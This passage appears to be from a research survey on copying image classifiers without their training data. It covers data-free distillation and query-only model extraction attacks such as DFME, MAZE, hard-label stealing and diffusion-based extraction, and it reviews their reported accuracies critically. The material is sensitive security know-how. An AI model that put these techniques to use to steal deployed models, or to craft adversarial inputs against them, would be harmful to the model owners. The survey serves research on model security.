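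The Vendi score estimates how many distinct images a set contains. It starts from a matrix $K$ of similarities between the $n$ images, with ones on the diagonal. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

Four identical images score 1, and four completely different ones score 4. Two pairs of duplicates give eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0, and a score of 2. The calculation needs no real images, so someone copying the network could use it. However, a set of unrelated noise patterns can also score highly.

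The Fréchet distance compares the features of real and synthetic images as if each set followed a normal distribution. With means $\mu_r, \mu_s$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_s$, it is

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\big).$$

For a single feature, this reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_s)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_s)^2$. If the real images have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a repetitive synthetic set with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.2 is at a distance of 0.64 from them. The usual version takes its features from the Inception network, but the formula works equally well with the teacher's pooled activations. DeepInversion already reduces part of this distance in teacher features, but it does not match the covariances between channels.

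### Rewarding disagreement

Adaptive DeepInversion brings the student into the search for images. Yin and colleagues add the term $1-\mathrm{JS}(p_T,p_S)$ to the loss, where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the outputs of teacher and student. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each output with their average $M=\tfrac12(p_T+p_S)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_T,p_S)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\Vert\,M).$$

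If the teacher gives an image 90% for cat and 10% for dog, the divergence is 0 when the student agrees, 0.10 when it gives 50% to each, and 0.37 when it reverses the two. Minimising the loss therefore favours images that the student gets wrong, while the class term keeps the teacher confident about them. On CIFAR-10, the copier makes a new batch after every 50 student updates and adds it to the existing set.

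| Teacher and student (CIFAR-10) | DeepInversion | With the disagreement term | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 to VGG-11 | 84.16% | 90.78% | 6.6 |
| VGG-11 to ResNet-18 | 83.82% | 90.36% | 6.5 |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 91.43% | 93.26% | 1.8 |

The disagreement term helps most where plain DeepInversion does worst. This was also true when Yin and colleagues replaced the stored batch-norm statistics of a VGG-11 with statistics from a small number of real images. The term made up for much of what the poorer statistics left out, raising the student's accuracy from 61.78% to 84.28% with statistics from one image, and from 83.64% to 90.52% with statistics from 100 images.

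On ImageNet, the term raised the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with half its filters removed from 55.9% to 60.7%. Some of that gain may come from having more images, because the adaptive version added tens of thousands to the original 165,000. But the new images also had new content, such as hands around the devices in the class "hand-held computer".

### Contrastive inversion

Fang, Song and colleagues compare each new image with earlier ones directly. A small extra network $h$ turns the teacher's features into a vector, and cosine similarity measures how alike two vectors are. For an image $x$, a randomly altered version $x^+$ and other images $x_j$, including a sample from a store of finished ones, the contrastive loss is

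$$L_{\mathrm{cr}} = -\ln\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,x^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(x,x_j)/\tau)}.$$

One loss term is low when an image resembles its own altered version and differs from most other images. The method also starts a new generator for every batch, so no single generator has to represent the whole dataset. Another term favors images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ, but only when both choose the same top class, which keeps the search near the decision boundary.

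| Version (WRN-40-2 teacher, WRN-16-1 student) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 90.01% | 57.91% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 85.97% | 56.41% |
| Without the generator | 83.65% | 54.15% |
| Without the disagreement term | 87.71% | 56.88% |

The contrastive loss raises student accuracy by four points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.5 on CIFAR-100. The generator appears to matter more, but removing it also disrupts the contrastive step, because optimising pixels separately changes only those inside each crop.

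The Fréchet distance in Inception's final features fell from 77.49 without the contrastive loss to 62.12 with a moderate weight on it. Doubling the weight barely changed the distance, which was 62.63. A generator trained on real CIFAR-10 images scored 29.3, so the inverted images were still far from the real distribution. Even so, the student's accuracy came within about a percentage point of the 91.12% that the same network reached when trained on real images and labels.

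### Generators that drift

When a generator keeps searching for disagreement, its images change as the student improves. The student can then forget how to match the teacher on the earlier images. Do, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Momentum Adversarial Distillation*, keep a second generator whose weights $\tilde\theta$ are a running average of the first one's weights $\theta$:

$$\tilde\theta_t = 0.95\,\tilde\theta_{t-1} + 0.05\,\theta_t .$$

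A past version's influence halves after about 14 updates. The student trains on images from both generators. Do and colleagues compared this method with Micaelli and Storkey's, which uses only the current generator, and with one that stores and replays old images.

| Task | Teacher | Current generator only | Stored images added | Averaged generator added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 92.38% | 92.09% | 92.64% |
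| CIFAR-100 | 75.65% | 62.59% | 61.25% | 64.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.47% | 59.75% | 58.66% | 62.32% |
| ImageNet | 56.52% | 41.23% | 43.30% | 45.48% |

The benefit is negligible on CIFAR-10 but reaches four points on ImageNet, where the student has more to forget. Extra images alone do not explain it, because the student with stored images also received extra ones and did worse on three of the four tasks. The stored images seem to go out of date. When the student's learning rate dropped, its error on them jumped and sometimes did not recover.

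The averaged generator cannot replace the current one. On CIFAR-100, a student trained only on the averaged generator's images finished with 1.08% accuracy, about the same as guessing, because the images changed too slowly for it to keep learning. Running both generators adds about 40% to the training time.

ImageNet also needed a change to the generator. With 1,000 classes, a student can confidently misclassify any image in 999 ways, and Do and colleagues suspect that their generator kept switching between them. They gave the generator a target class for each image, which let a single generator cover all 1,000 classes.

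### Variety from text and diffusion models

Variety can also come from outside the generator, as in NAYER and UniDFKD, which use text about the classes. Lyu and colleagues describe NAYER's text as a way to speed up training. Captions in UniDFKD bring gains of 1 to 7 points, but they add knowledge as well as variety, so the gains can't be attributed to variety alone.

*Is Synthetic Data From Diffusion Models Ready for Knowledge Distillation?* (2023) describes students trained on images that a diffusion model generates from the class labels. Adding more of these images raised accuracy by a large margin, whereas earlier methods gained less from larger sets because their images lacked variety. *Towards Effective Data-Free Knowledge Distillation via Diverse Diffusion Augmentation* (2024) combines the two approaches by using diffusion to vary inverted images. Diffusion models are themselves trained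 on large collections of pictures, so "no data" here means only that the copier has none of the teacher's training data.

### Students that never see a realistic image

The BigGAN comparison on ImageNet showed that better-looking images do not necessarily train better students. One explanation, from *Relation-Guided Adversarial Learning for Data-free Knowledge Transfer* (2024), is that a generator's images can look better than DeepInversion's but still lie too close together in feature space to cover it. Other researchers do not try to make the images realistic.

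Frank and Davis (2023), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Using Adversarially Perturbed OpenGL Shader Images*, render images from 1,089 shaders, which are short graphics programs that draw abstract patterns. They discard the plainest images and choose 25,000 that spread evenly over the classes the teacher assigns. During training, they alter each image in up to 12 small steps until the teacher's prediction changes to a chosen class. The student trains on the last image before the change, the first one after it, and a copy of each moved one step further from the decision boundary.

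In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) train the student on images made from one photograph. They cut it into thousands of crops, then rotate, shear and recolour them, and during training they paste parts of one crop into another. The student learns to match the teacher's soft labels on these images. This method does not need the teacher's weights.

Braun and colleagues' method, CAKE, starts from noise and makes pairs of images for different classes. It reduces the distance between the teacher's logits for the two images in each pair, which draws both towards the boundary between the classes. Noise in the search spreads the pairs along the boundary. Braun and colleagues argue that a student needs to learn where the boundary is, and can do so without a realistic set of images.

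| Images | Teacher and student | CIFAR-10: teacher | CIFAR-10: student | CIFAR-100: teacher | CIFAR-100: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaders | Same design | 96.21% | 95.18% | 77.82% | 76.67% |
| Shaders | Large teacher, ResNet-18 student | 96.21% | 94.12% | 77.82% | 71.73% |
| One photograph | WRN-40-4 for both | 95.42% | 94.14% | 78.14% | 73.80% |
| CAKE | ResNet-34 teacher, ResNet-18 student | 91.8% | 78.9% | – | – |

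The photograph result is unusually easy to compare with that of *Dream Distillation*, whose teacher had the same design and almost the same accuracy. The same-size student there reached 88.5% with the owner's metadata, while a single unrelated photograph led to 94.14%, probably helped by heavier augmentation and longer training. For this task, at least, a copier could use a picture from the internet instead of the metadata without losing accuracy.

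The content of the photograph matters:

| Source image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.30% | 19.50% |
| Space telescope picture | 88.18% | 39.68% |
| Bridge | 92.24% | 57.87% |
| City | 93.13% | 64.85% |
| Animals | 93.28% | 66.12% |

These students had 16 layers instead of 40. Across 23 more pictures, accuracy rose roughly with compressed file size, which is larger for more detailed pictures. The variety therefore seems to come from detail, although almost none of the classes appear in the picture.

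Ablations of the shader method also suggest that variety matters more than closeness to the boundary. The ResNet-18 student still reached 93.07% on CIFAR-10 without any alterations to move images towards the boundary, only a point less than with the full method. It reached 34.67% with the boundary images but without augmentation or mixup. Either strong augmentation or mixup alone brought it back to about 93%.

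CAKE's ablation supports the same conclusion. In a shorter run than the one in the table, the student scored 15.6% when the images only maximised the teacher's confidence. Adding the contrastive pairs raised this to 39.7%, and encouraging the teacher's soft labels as well raised it to 42.5%. The largest single gain, to 71.0%, came from adding a term that favours smooth images, which reflects a general assumption about pictures, not the boundary. CAKE's final 78.9% is still well below the 91.43% of plain DeepInversion with the same two designs. Unlike DeepInversion, CAKE doesn't need batch-norm statistics, but it does need gradients with respect to the input, so query access isn't enough.

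All these methods lose more accuracy when there are many classes and the student is small. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-20 student of a ResNet-56 teacher reached 52.43% when trained on the photograph and 67.04% when trained on the real images. On Tiny ImageNet, the ResNet-18 student trained on shader images reached 56.05%, against 61.81% for the same network trained on true labels. Asano and Saeed still report over 69% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet from one photograph, but only 43.8% with hard labels alone.

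The approach also works for sound, a kind of private data that *Dream Distillation* left to future work. A student trained on clips from one five-minute recording recognised spoken commands with 84.19% accuracy, compared with 94.86% for a student trained on the original recordings.

### The price of synthetic images

Yin and colleagues needed 2,800 hours on NVIDIA V100 graphics processors (GPUs) to make 215,000 images with DeepInversion at ImageNet size, or about 47 seconds per image. Their later schedule, which starts with smaller images, cut the time by a factor of 10.7, to about 260 hours.

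Fang, Mo and colleagues, in *Up to 100x Faster Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, reduced computing time much further. They observed that images from one dataset share features such as fur, which older methods rebuild from scratch for every image. Their generator begins each batch from a shared starting point, takes a few steps to produce the images, then moves the starting point slightly towards the result. With 50 steps per batch, they made 140,000 ImageNet-size images in 6.28 GPU-hours, compared with the 166 hours they reported for DeepInversion. Students with the teacher's ResNet-50 design reached 68.61% accuracy with the faster method and 68.00% with DeepInversion. The faster method takes about 0.16 seconds per image, almost 300 times less than in the original DeepInversion experiment, though the hardware may differ.

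Fang, Mo and colleagues compared several methods on the CIFAR datasets, using a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. The hours they report cover making the images but not training the student.

| Source of images | GPU-hours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive DeepInversion | 42.1 | 93.26% | 61.32% |
| Contrastive inversion | about 19 | 94.84% | 77.04% |
| Generator from *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* | 2.7 | 92.22% | 74.47% |
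| Micaelli and Storkey's generator | 1.7 | 93.32% | 67.74% |
| Shared starting point, 10 steps | 0.3 | 94.05% | 74.34% |
| Shared starting point, 2 steps | 0.06 | 92.62% | 69.76% |
| Real images | – | 95.20% | 77.87% |

The method that uses the most computation is not the most accurate. On CIFAR-100, contrastive inversion was 2.7 points more accurate than the ten-step method but took about 70 times as long. On CIFAR-10, it was less than a point more accurate.

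Methods without a separate image-generation stage can move the computation into the student's training. Frank and Davis alter 25,000 shader images in up to 12 steps per epoch for 400 epochs, or up to 120 million image updates in total. DeepInversion uses 100 million updates to make 50,000 CIFAR images. Skipping Frank and Davis's alterations avoids nearly all of their method's image updates and lowers the student's accuracy by about one point.

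### Quantity, variety, clarity and time

More images help only if they add new content or increase the variety that augmentation can produce. With 500 shader images per class, the CIFAR-10 student averaged 62.83% accuracy over three runs, and the results varied widely. It reached 90.93% with 1,000 images per class, 94.12% with 2,500 and 94.59% with 5,000. Doubling the training time with 2,500 per class gave 94.61%, so by that point training longer improved accuracy about as much as adding images.

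Variety can also make an image's class less clear. Lyu and colleagues describe a conflict between the flat distribution that variety requires and the sharp one that teaching requires. When they mixed features from different classes to increase variety, image quality fluctuated during training, and they had to add a second task to stabilise it. *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports a milder conflict. Its images cover the range of real images much better than noise does, but a slightly smaller share of them falls close to real images.

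Saving computing time can also reduce image variety. *Large-Scale Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for ImageNet via Multi-Resolution Data Generation* (2024) notes that small images take less computing to generate but can differ less from one another, and adds a loss to keep their features apart. Using a single generator is fast, but Fang, Mo and colleagues found that students trained this way tended to fall further behind as the number of classes grew.

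### Choosing a student without real images

Someone copying a network has to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Researchers often make these choices with real images. For example, He and colleagues reported each student's best test accuracy, and Yin and colleagues tried three temperatures in their pruning experiments and reported the highest validation accuracy.

Frank and Davis keep the student from the last epoch instead. They also reran contrastive inversion and a replay method called PRE with their own teachers, after removing the code that selects the checkpoint with the best score on validation images. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 student trained with contrastive inversion averaged 64.69% accuracy, compared with the 94.84% that Fang, Song and colleagues had reported using a different teacher. PRE averaged 60.67%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points over three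 runs.

The rerun changed both the teacher and the selection rule, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the drop. Frank and Davis used the published settings, which may not have suited the new teachers. But a copier would also have a new teacher and no real images for tuning, so published accuracies are closer to what a method can achieve than to what a copier should expect from a single attempt.

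A copier could partly get around this by measuring how often the student agrees with the teacher on public photographs, which requires no true labels. But these photographs might differ from the images in the teacher's real task, and a copier who has enough of them could train the student on them instead.

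## Experiments with query access only

A copier with only query access cannot read the pooled activations that *Dream Distillation* used as targets or the batch-norm statistics that DeepInversion matches. They also cannot backpropagate through the teacher, so a single query does not reveal how to change an image's pixels.

Having only query access makes it harder to produce good images, but no harder to train the student on them. The teacher's output for an image does not depend on the student's weights, so the copier needs only that output and the student's gradients, which they can compute.

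### Estimating a gradient from queries

A copier can estimate a gradient by changing an image slightly and measuring how the loss changes. Let $L(x)$ be a loss that depends on the teacher's output for an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values. The copier picks $m$ random directions $u_i$ of length one and a small step $\epsilon$, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i .$$

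The factor $d$ is there because one random direction captures only a small part of the gradient.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the loss is $3x_1 + x_2$, so the true gradient is $(3, 1)$. In the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, the loss rises by 2.6 per unit of distance, which gives an estimate of $2 \times 2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16)$. In the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, perpendicular to the first, it rises by 1.8, which gives $(2.88, -2.16)$. The average of the two estimates is $(3, 1)$. This took three queries, one for the original image and one for each direction.

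A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the same procedure needs 3,073 queries for one accurate gradient. Someone with the weights can compute it with one forward and one backward pass. *Dream Distillation* made 25 million image updates, which would require about 77 billion queries. Using a single random direction per update reduces the total to 50 million, but the estimate is then nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

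### A generator that searches for disagreement

Two teams working at the same time found a cheaper way to use these estimates. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and Truong, Maini and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME), use them to train a generator, so that each estimate improves all later images and not just one. Both methods adapt the contest that Micaelli and Storkey ran with the teacher's weights. Each round has two stages:

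1. The generator turns random noise into a batch of images. The copier queries the teacher with these images and with slightly shifted versions, and estimates how each pixel affects the disagreement between teacher and student. Ordinary backpropagation carries the estimate through the generator, and its weights change to increase the disagreement.
2. The generator makes several new batches, the teacher labels them, and the student trains to reduce the disagreement.

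The copier estimates the gradient for the 3,072 pixel values because the generator itself has millions of weights.

With batches of $B$ images, $m$ directions, $N_G$ generator steps and $N_S$ student steps, a round uses $B\,(N_G(m+1)+N_S)$ queries. MAZE uses batches of 128, ten directions, one generator step and five student steps, for a total of 2,048 queries per round. Only five in every 16 queries train the student. DFME uses the same numbers of steps but one direction, so five in every seven queries train the student.

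Truong and colleagues needed 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction, and 20 million with ten. The crude estimate from one direction works because it never points the wrong way, since if the loss falls along that direction, the difference is negative and the estimate reverses. When they flipped the sign at random half the time, the student never exceeded 20% accuracy. But Kariyappa and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell with fewer than ten directions, so the best number seems to depend on the rest of the method.

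The two methods also measure the disagreement between student and teacher differently. MAZE uses the KL divergence, whose gradient shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, so the generator's training signal weakens. DFME adds up the absolute differences between the logits, which raised the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1%. Most services return probabilities rather than logits, but a copier can take the logarithm of each probability and subtract the average of the logarithms. Logits of 5, 3 and −1 become 2.67, 0.67 and −3.33, which preserves the differences between them. For the three teachers that Truong and colleagues checked, the true logits already averaged almost zero, so this method recovered them nearly exactly.

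| Task | MAZE: teacher | MAZE: student, 30 million queries | DFME: teacher | DFME: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.04% | 82.9% | – | – |
| GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) | 97.43% | 88.31% | – | – |
| SVHN | 95.25% | 94.32% | 96.2% | 95.2% (2 million queries) |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 89.85% | 95.5% | 88.1% (20 million queries) |

The students reached between 91% and 99% of their teachers' accuracy. SVHN is an easy target, since students trained on random noise alone reached 78% in one study and 84% in the other. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained student in *MAZE* did no better than guessing.

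Kariyappa and colleagues also ran their attack with the teacher's true gradients. This improved accuracy by 3.8% on average with smaller query budgets, but the difference was negligible at 30 million queries. A copier without the gradients therefore needs many more queries but loses little accuracy. The published budgets also leave out the queries used to find good settings, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge.

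The MAZE result is in some doubt. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce it from the published description and got only 45.6% on CIFAR-10.

*MAZE* and the DFME study both compared synthetic images with photographs from CIFAR-100, and their results conflict. In *MAZE*, the photographs gave 82.56% accuracy, less than the synthetic images. In the DFME study, the photographs gave 93.5% and the synthetic images 88.1%. The photographs were at a severe disadvantage in *MAZE* because the copier queried only the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, while the generator used 30 million queries. Less suitable pictures did much worse in the DFME study, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 66.6% with images of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits.

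These budgets matter less when the model runs on the copier's own phone. Cake Lab's project page, *Data-Free Model Extraction*, describes on-device models as more exposed because queries to them are usually free and unlimited.

### When the teacher returns only the top class

Finite differences work badly with hard labels. A tiny change to an image almost never changes the top class, so the measured difference is nearly always zero.

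Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, use the student's gradients in place of the teacher's, so training the generator takes no queries. These gradients become more useful as the student improves. The generator is trained to produce images that resemble a "proxy" collection and that the student assigns evenly to the classes. The proxy collection can be photographs of unrelated objects or computer-drawn shapes on plain backgrounds. To even out the classes, training minimises $\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$, which is lowest when all classes are equally common. Here $\alpha_j$ is the average probability that the student gives to class $j$ over a batch.

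Sanyal and colleagues reported 85.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using about 8 million queries, compared with 4 billion for ZSDB3KD, an earlier hard-label method. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues got 79.61% when they ran Sanyal's method on their own teacher in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023).

Beetham and colleagues do without proxy images by training two students, $S_1$ and $S_2$, on the answers of the teacher $T$. The generator looks for images on which the students disagree with each other. For any image,

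$$\lVert S_1(x)-S_2(x)\rVert \le \lVert S_1(x)-T(x)\rVert + \lVert S_2(x)-T(x)\rVert .$$

If the students' outputs are 0.6 apart, at least one of them must be 0.3 or more from the teacher's, so that student can learn from the image. The copier has both students and can compute exact gradients to search for images on which they disagree, without querying the teacher. One round therefore needs five-sevenths as many queries as DFME. The search can miss images on which both students make the same mistake, because the distance between their outputs is then zero, however wrong they are.

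| Task | Teacher | DFME, soft labels | Dual Students, soft labels | DFME, hard labels | Dual Students, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.66% | 99.15% | 99.36% | 97.85% | 99.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.84% | 85.17% | 91.17% | 48.91% | 80.53% |
| GTSRB | 97.21% | 96.35% | 96.40% | 85.69% | 93.20% |
| SVHN | 96.20% | 95.33% | 95.72% | 93.87% | 95.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.10% | 91.34% | 68.40% | 78.72% |
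| CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 26.46% | 45.32% | 6.91% | 9.77% |

The Dual Students figures come from averaging the two students' outputs, which usually raises accuracy slightly. Hard labels make little difference for digits and traffic signs, but they lower accuracy by almost 13 points on CIFAR-10 and make the copy useless on CIFAR-100. Beetham and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to their generator, which has no term that spreads its images over the classes. This is plausible, since the method of Sanyal and colleagues has such a term and reached 35.78% with hard labels in the same tests.

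Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, tested that term on its own. They trained the generator only to balance the classes, without proxy images or a search for inputs on which the student and teacher disagree. With soft labels and 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the student reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for DFME and 89.6% for the soft-label version of Sanyal and colleagues' method. The teacher's accuracy was 93.0%.

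They also used entropy to measure how evenly the teacher's answers to different image collections were spread over the ten classes. The maximum entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.30$.

| Images sent to the CIFAR-10 teacher | Entropy of its answers | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' synthetic images | 1.95 | 88.5% |
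| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Photographs of faces worked less well than noise, so realistic images don't help if the teacher puts them all in a few classes. The ranking doesn't follow entropy exactly, since house numbers beat noise despite their lower entropy, and it covers only six collections. In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) generate images that are spread evenly across the classes but lie close to the teacher's decision boundaries, where they are harder to classify.

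Copies made from queries can also have high fidelity. Liu and colleagues' student gave the same answer as its teacher on 92.1% of the 10,000 test images but was right on only 88.5%. It must have given the same wrong answer as the teacher on at least 360 of the roughly 700 images the teacher got wrong.

Beetham and colleagues tested whether the copies help with reconnaissance, that is, preparing attacks on the teacher. They altered images to fool a copy of the CIFAR-10 teacher, changing each pixel value by at most 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, then showed the images to the teacher. Images made with the soft-label copy fooled the teacher 91% of the time, and those made with the hard-label copy 62% of the time. Images made with a separate network trained on the real CIFAR-10 images fooled it 55% of the time. This agrees with Micaelli and Storkey's white-box result.

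### Accuracy that swings during the attack

Do and colleagues used a second, averaged generator to counter drift in the generator's images. This drift probably also makes the student's accuracy unstable in attacks that rely only on queries. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) tracked the accuracy of DisGUIDE, a hard-label method from 2023 that also searches for disagreement between students. On CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real images cannot see these swings, so the quality of the copy depends partly on when the attacker happens to stop.

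Nguyen and colleagues' own method, MetaDFME, makes the images change less from round to round. It keeps a base generator with weights $\theta$. In each round a copy of the base takes two training steps towards images that divide the current students and balance the classes. The adapted copy, with weights $\hat\theta$, produces that round's images, and the base then moves part of the way towards it:

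$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\hat\theta-\theta).$$

The base gradually acquires the features that images from different rounds share. It is much like the shared starting point that Fang, Mo and colleagues used to speed up white-box inversion.

| Method | Labels | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Teacher* | – | – | 95.55% | 77.28% |
| DFME | Soft | 30 million | 59.09% | 24.26% |
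| DisGUIDE | Hard | 10 million | 81.82% | 50.21% |
| MetaDFME | Hard | 10 million | 85.24% | 56.42% |

These accuracies were measured at the end of the attack, and they happen to overstate MetaDFME's lead late in the attack, which is closer to two points than three. Over the last quarter of the queries, MetaDFME averaged 82.95% on CIFAR-10 and DisGUIDE averaged 80.94%. The lead was much larger in the second quarter, when MetaDFME averaged 76.37% and DisGUIDE averaged 61.20%.

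DFME's 59.09% is far below the 89.9% that Truong and colleagues reported for the same number of queries, and below the 86.9% that Liu and colleagues measured with 20 million. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the DisGUIDE experiments had rescaled the teacher's data to pixel values from −1 to 1, exactly the range that the generator produces. A real attacker would rarely know the right range, so the team removed this advantage from all their runs. Its removal may explain part of the drop, which suggests that success can depend on small conveniences in the experimental set-up.

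### Inversion by queries, without a generator

*ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) returns to optimising images one at a time. Each image starts as a smooth colour gradient with a chosen target class. At every step, the copier tries eight random directions, estimates which change would raise the teacher's probability for that class, and adjusts the pixels. The student later trains on randomly altered versions of the finished images, with a new label from the teacher for each version.

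The method needs fewer queries because it draws its random directions on a coarse grid. Each direction is a 4 by 4 pattern of colours, enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels. Once the teacher's confidence reaches 50%, the grid becomes 8 by 8. This gives 48 independent directions at first and 192 later, compared with 3,072 at full resolution.

A ResNet-18 student trained on 40,000 synthetic images reached 87.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.31% for its ResNet-34 teacher. Making the images took 36 million queries, about 900 per image, and labelling them for training took another 8 million. With 200,000 images the student reached 91.32%, but making them took 161 million queries, and labelling them at the same rate would add 40 million.

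This is a surprisingly good result for images that only have to make the teacher confident. When Yin and colleagues used that goal alone with exact gradients and the same two designs, the student reached 13.61%. The coarse directions probably explain why the student did better here, because they can only produce smooth, large-scale changes, which rules out speckled noise. Heavy augmentation presumably helped too.

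The number of queries needed varies greatly with the teacher. For AlexNet, an older design, making 40,000 CIFAR-10 images took 192 million queries, and the student reached 78.41% accuracy against the teacher's 84.95%. A small Fashion-MNIST teacher needed 755 million queries for 48,000 images. Mukherjee and colleagues report the best accuracy each student reached on the real test images, but a copier could not tell which result was best. DFME reached about the same accuracy as the 40,000-image run with less than half the queries, so a generator still seems more efficient.

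ZOPGA-KD needs the teacher's output scores. ZSDB3KD, the most similar method that needs only the teacher's predicted labels, also optimises individual images, but it used at least 4.4 billion queries on the AlexNet task and reached only 59.46% accuracy.

### Images from a public generator

All these attacks use many of their queries on images that are still close to noise. A copier can avoid this with a generator that already makes realistic pictures. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, use Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. They prompt it with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and train a student on the resulting images with the class names as labels. They then send some of the images to the teacher for the first time, once each, and continue training the student on the teacher's hard labels.

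On CIFAR-10, the student reached 80.6% accuracy with no queries, 81.51% with 5,000, and 87.86% with 200,000, compared with about 93% for the teacher. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy rose from 45.5% with no queries to 60.51% with 150,000, compared with 79.89% for the teacher.

Shi and colleagues compare these results with five earlier methods, including MAZE and DFME, all of which stayed below 13% on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries. The comparison is little evidence of how good those methods are, because DFME at its published settings uses 1,792 queries per round, so 5,000 queries run out before the third round is complete.

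*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) also uses Stable Diffusion, but searches for informative images instead of requesting them by name. Stable Diffusion generates each image from a compact array of numbers called a latent. DiMEx searches for latents whose images make the teacher's predictions as uncertain as possible. It does this with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next latent to try. It also makes a set of slight variations on each promising latent and queries the teacher with the resulting images.

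The table gives the percentage of answers on which student and teacher agree, with hard labels:

| Task | Method | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | DiMEx | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| SVHN | DFME | 35.6% | 75.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DiMEx | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 25.1% | 62.3% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | DiMEx | 20.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% |
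| CIFAR-100 | DFME | 5.0% | 18.0% | 40.0% |

The pretrained generator gives DiMEx a head start, which DFME makes up by 100,000 queries on the two easier tasks but not on CIFAR-100.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, DiMEx measures the teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its output. In the hard-label setting, where the teacher returns only its top class, that entropy is always zero, so it can't guide the search as described. Second, the DFME figures are hard to reconcile with earlier work. Truong and colleagues needed 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though their teacher returned probabilities, while Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% agreement after 100,000. Thesia and Suthar's teachers started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may make them easier to copy, but a hundredfold reduction in queries would still be remarkable.

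### Is a pretrained generator a hidden dataset?

Thesia and Suthar call their attack data-free because the copier has neither the teacher's training images nor a similar collection. This definition is reasonable for an owner who wants to know whether keeping the training images secret protects the model. Anyone can use Stable Diffusion, so an attack that relies on it needs no images that the owner could withhold.

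Under a stricter definition, the attack is not data-free, because Stable Diffusion learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures. A request for a frog draws on the frog pictures in that collection, so in that sense the copier is using a compressed photograph collection. The text encoder in UniDFKD raises the same question to a lesser degree. Beetham and colleagues are stricter still, and say that even the drawn shapes used by Sanyal and colleagues break "the truly data-free setting". *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) divides extraction attacks into data-free and data-based ones, but an attack that uses a pretrained generator fits neither category well.

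The results of Shi and colleagues support the stricter view. A student that reaches 80.6% without any queries has copied nothing from the teacher and can share its particular mistakes only by chance. The first 5,000 queries added about one point. The gain over the zero-query student, about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100, is a better measure of what the copier took. Studies that use a pretrained generator should report the zero-query student's score, because otherwise a classifier that the attacker could have built without the teacher looks like a stolen one.

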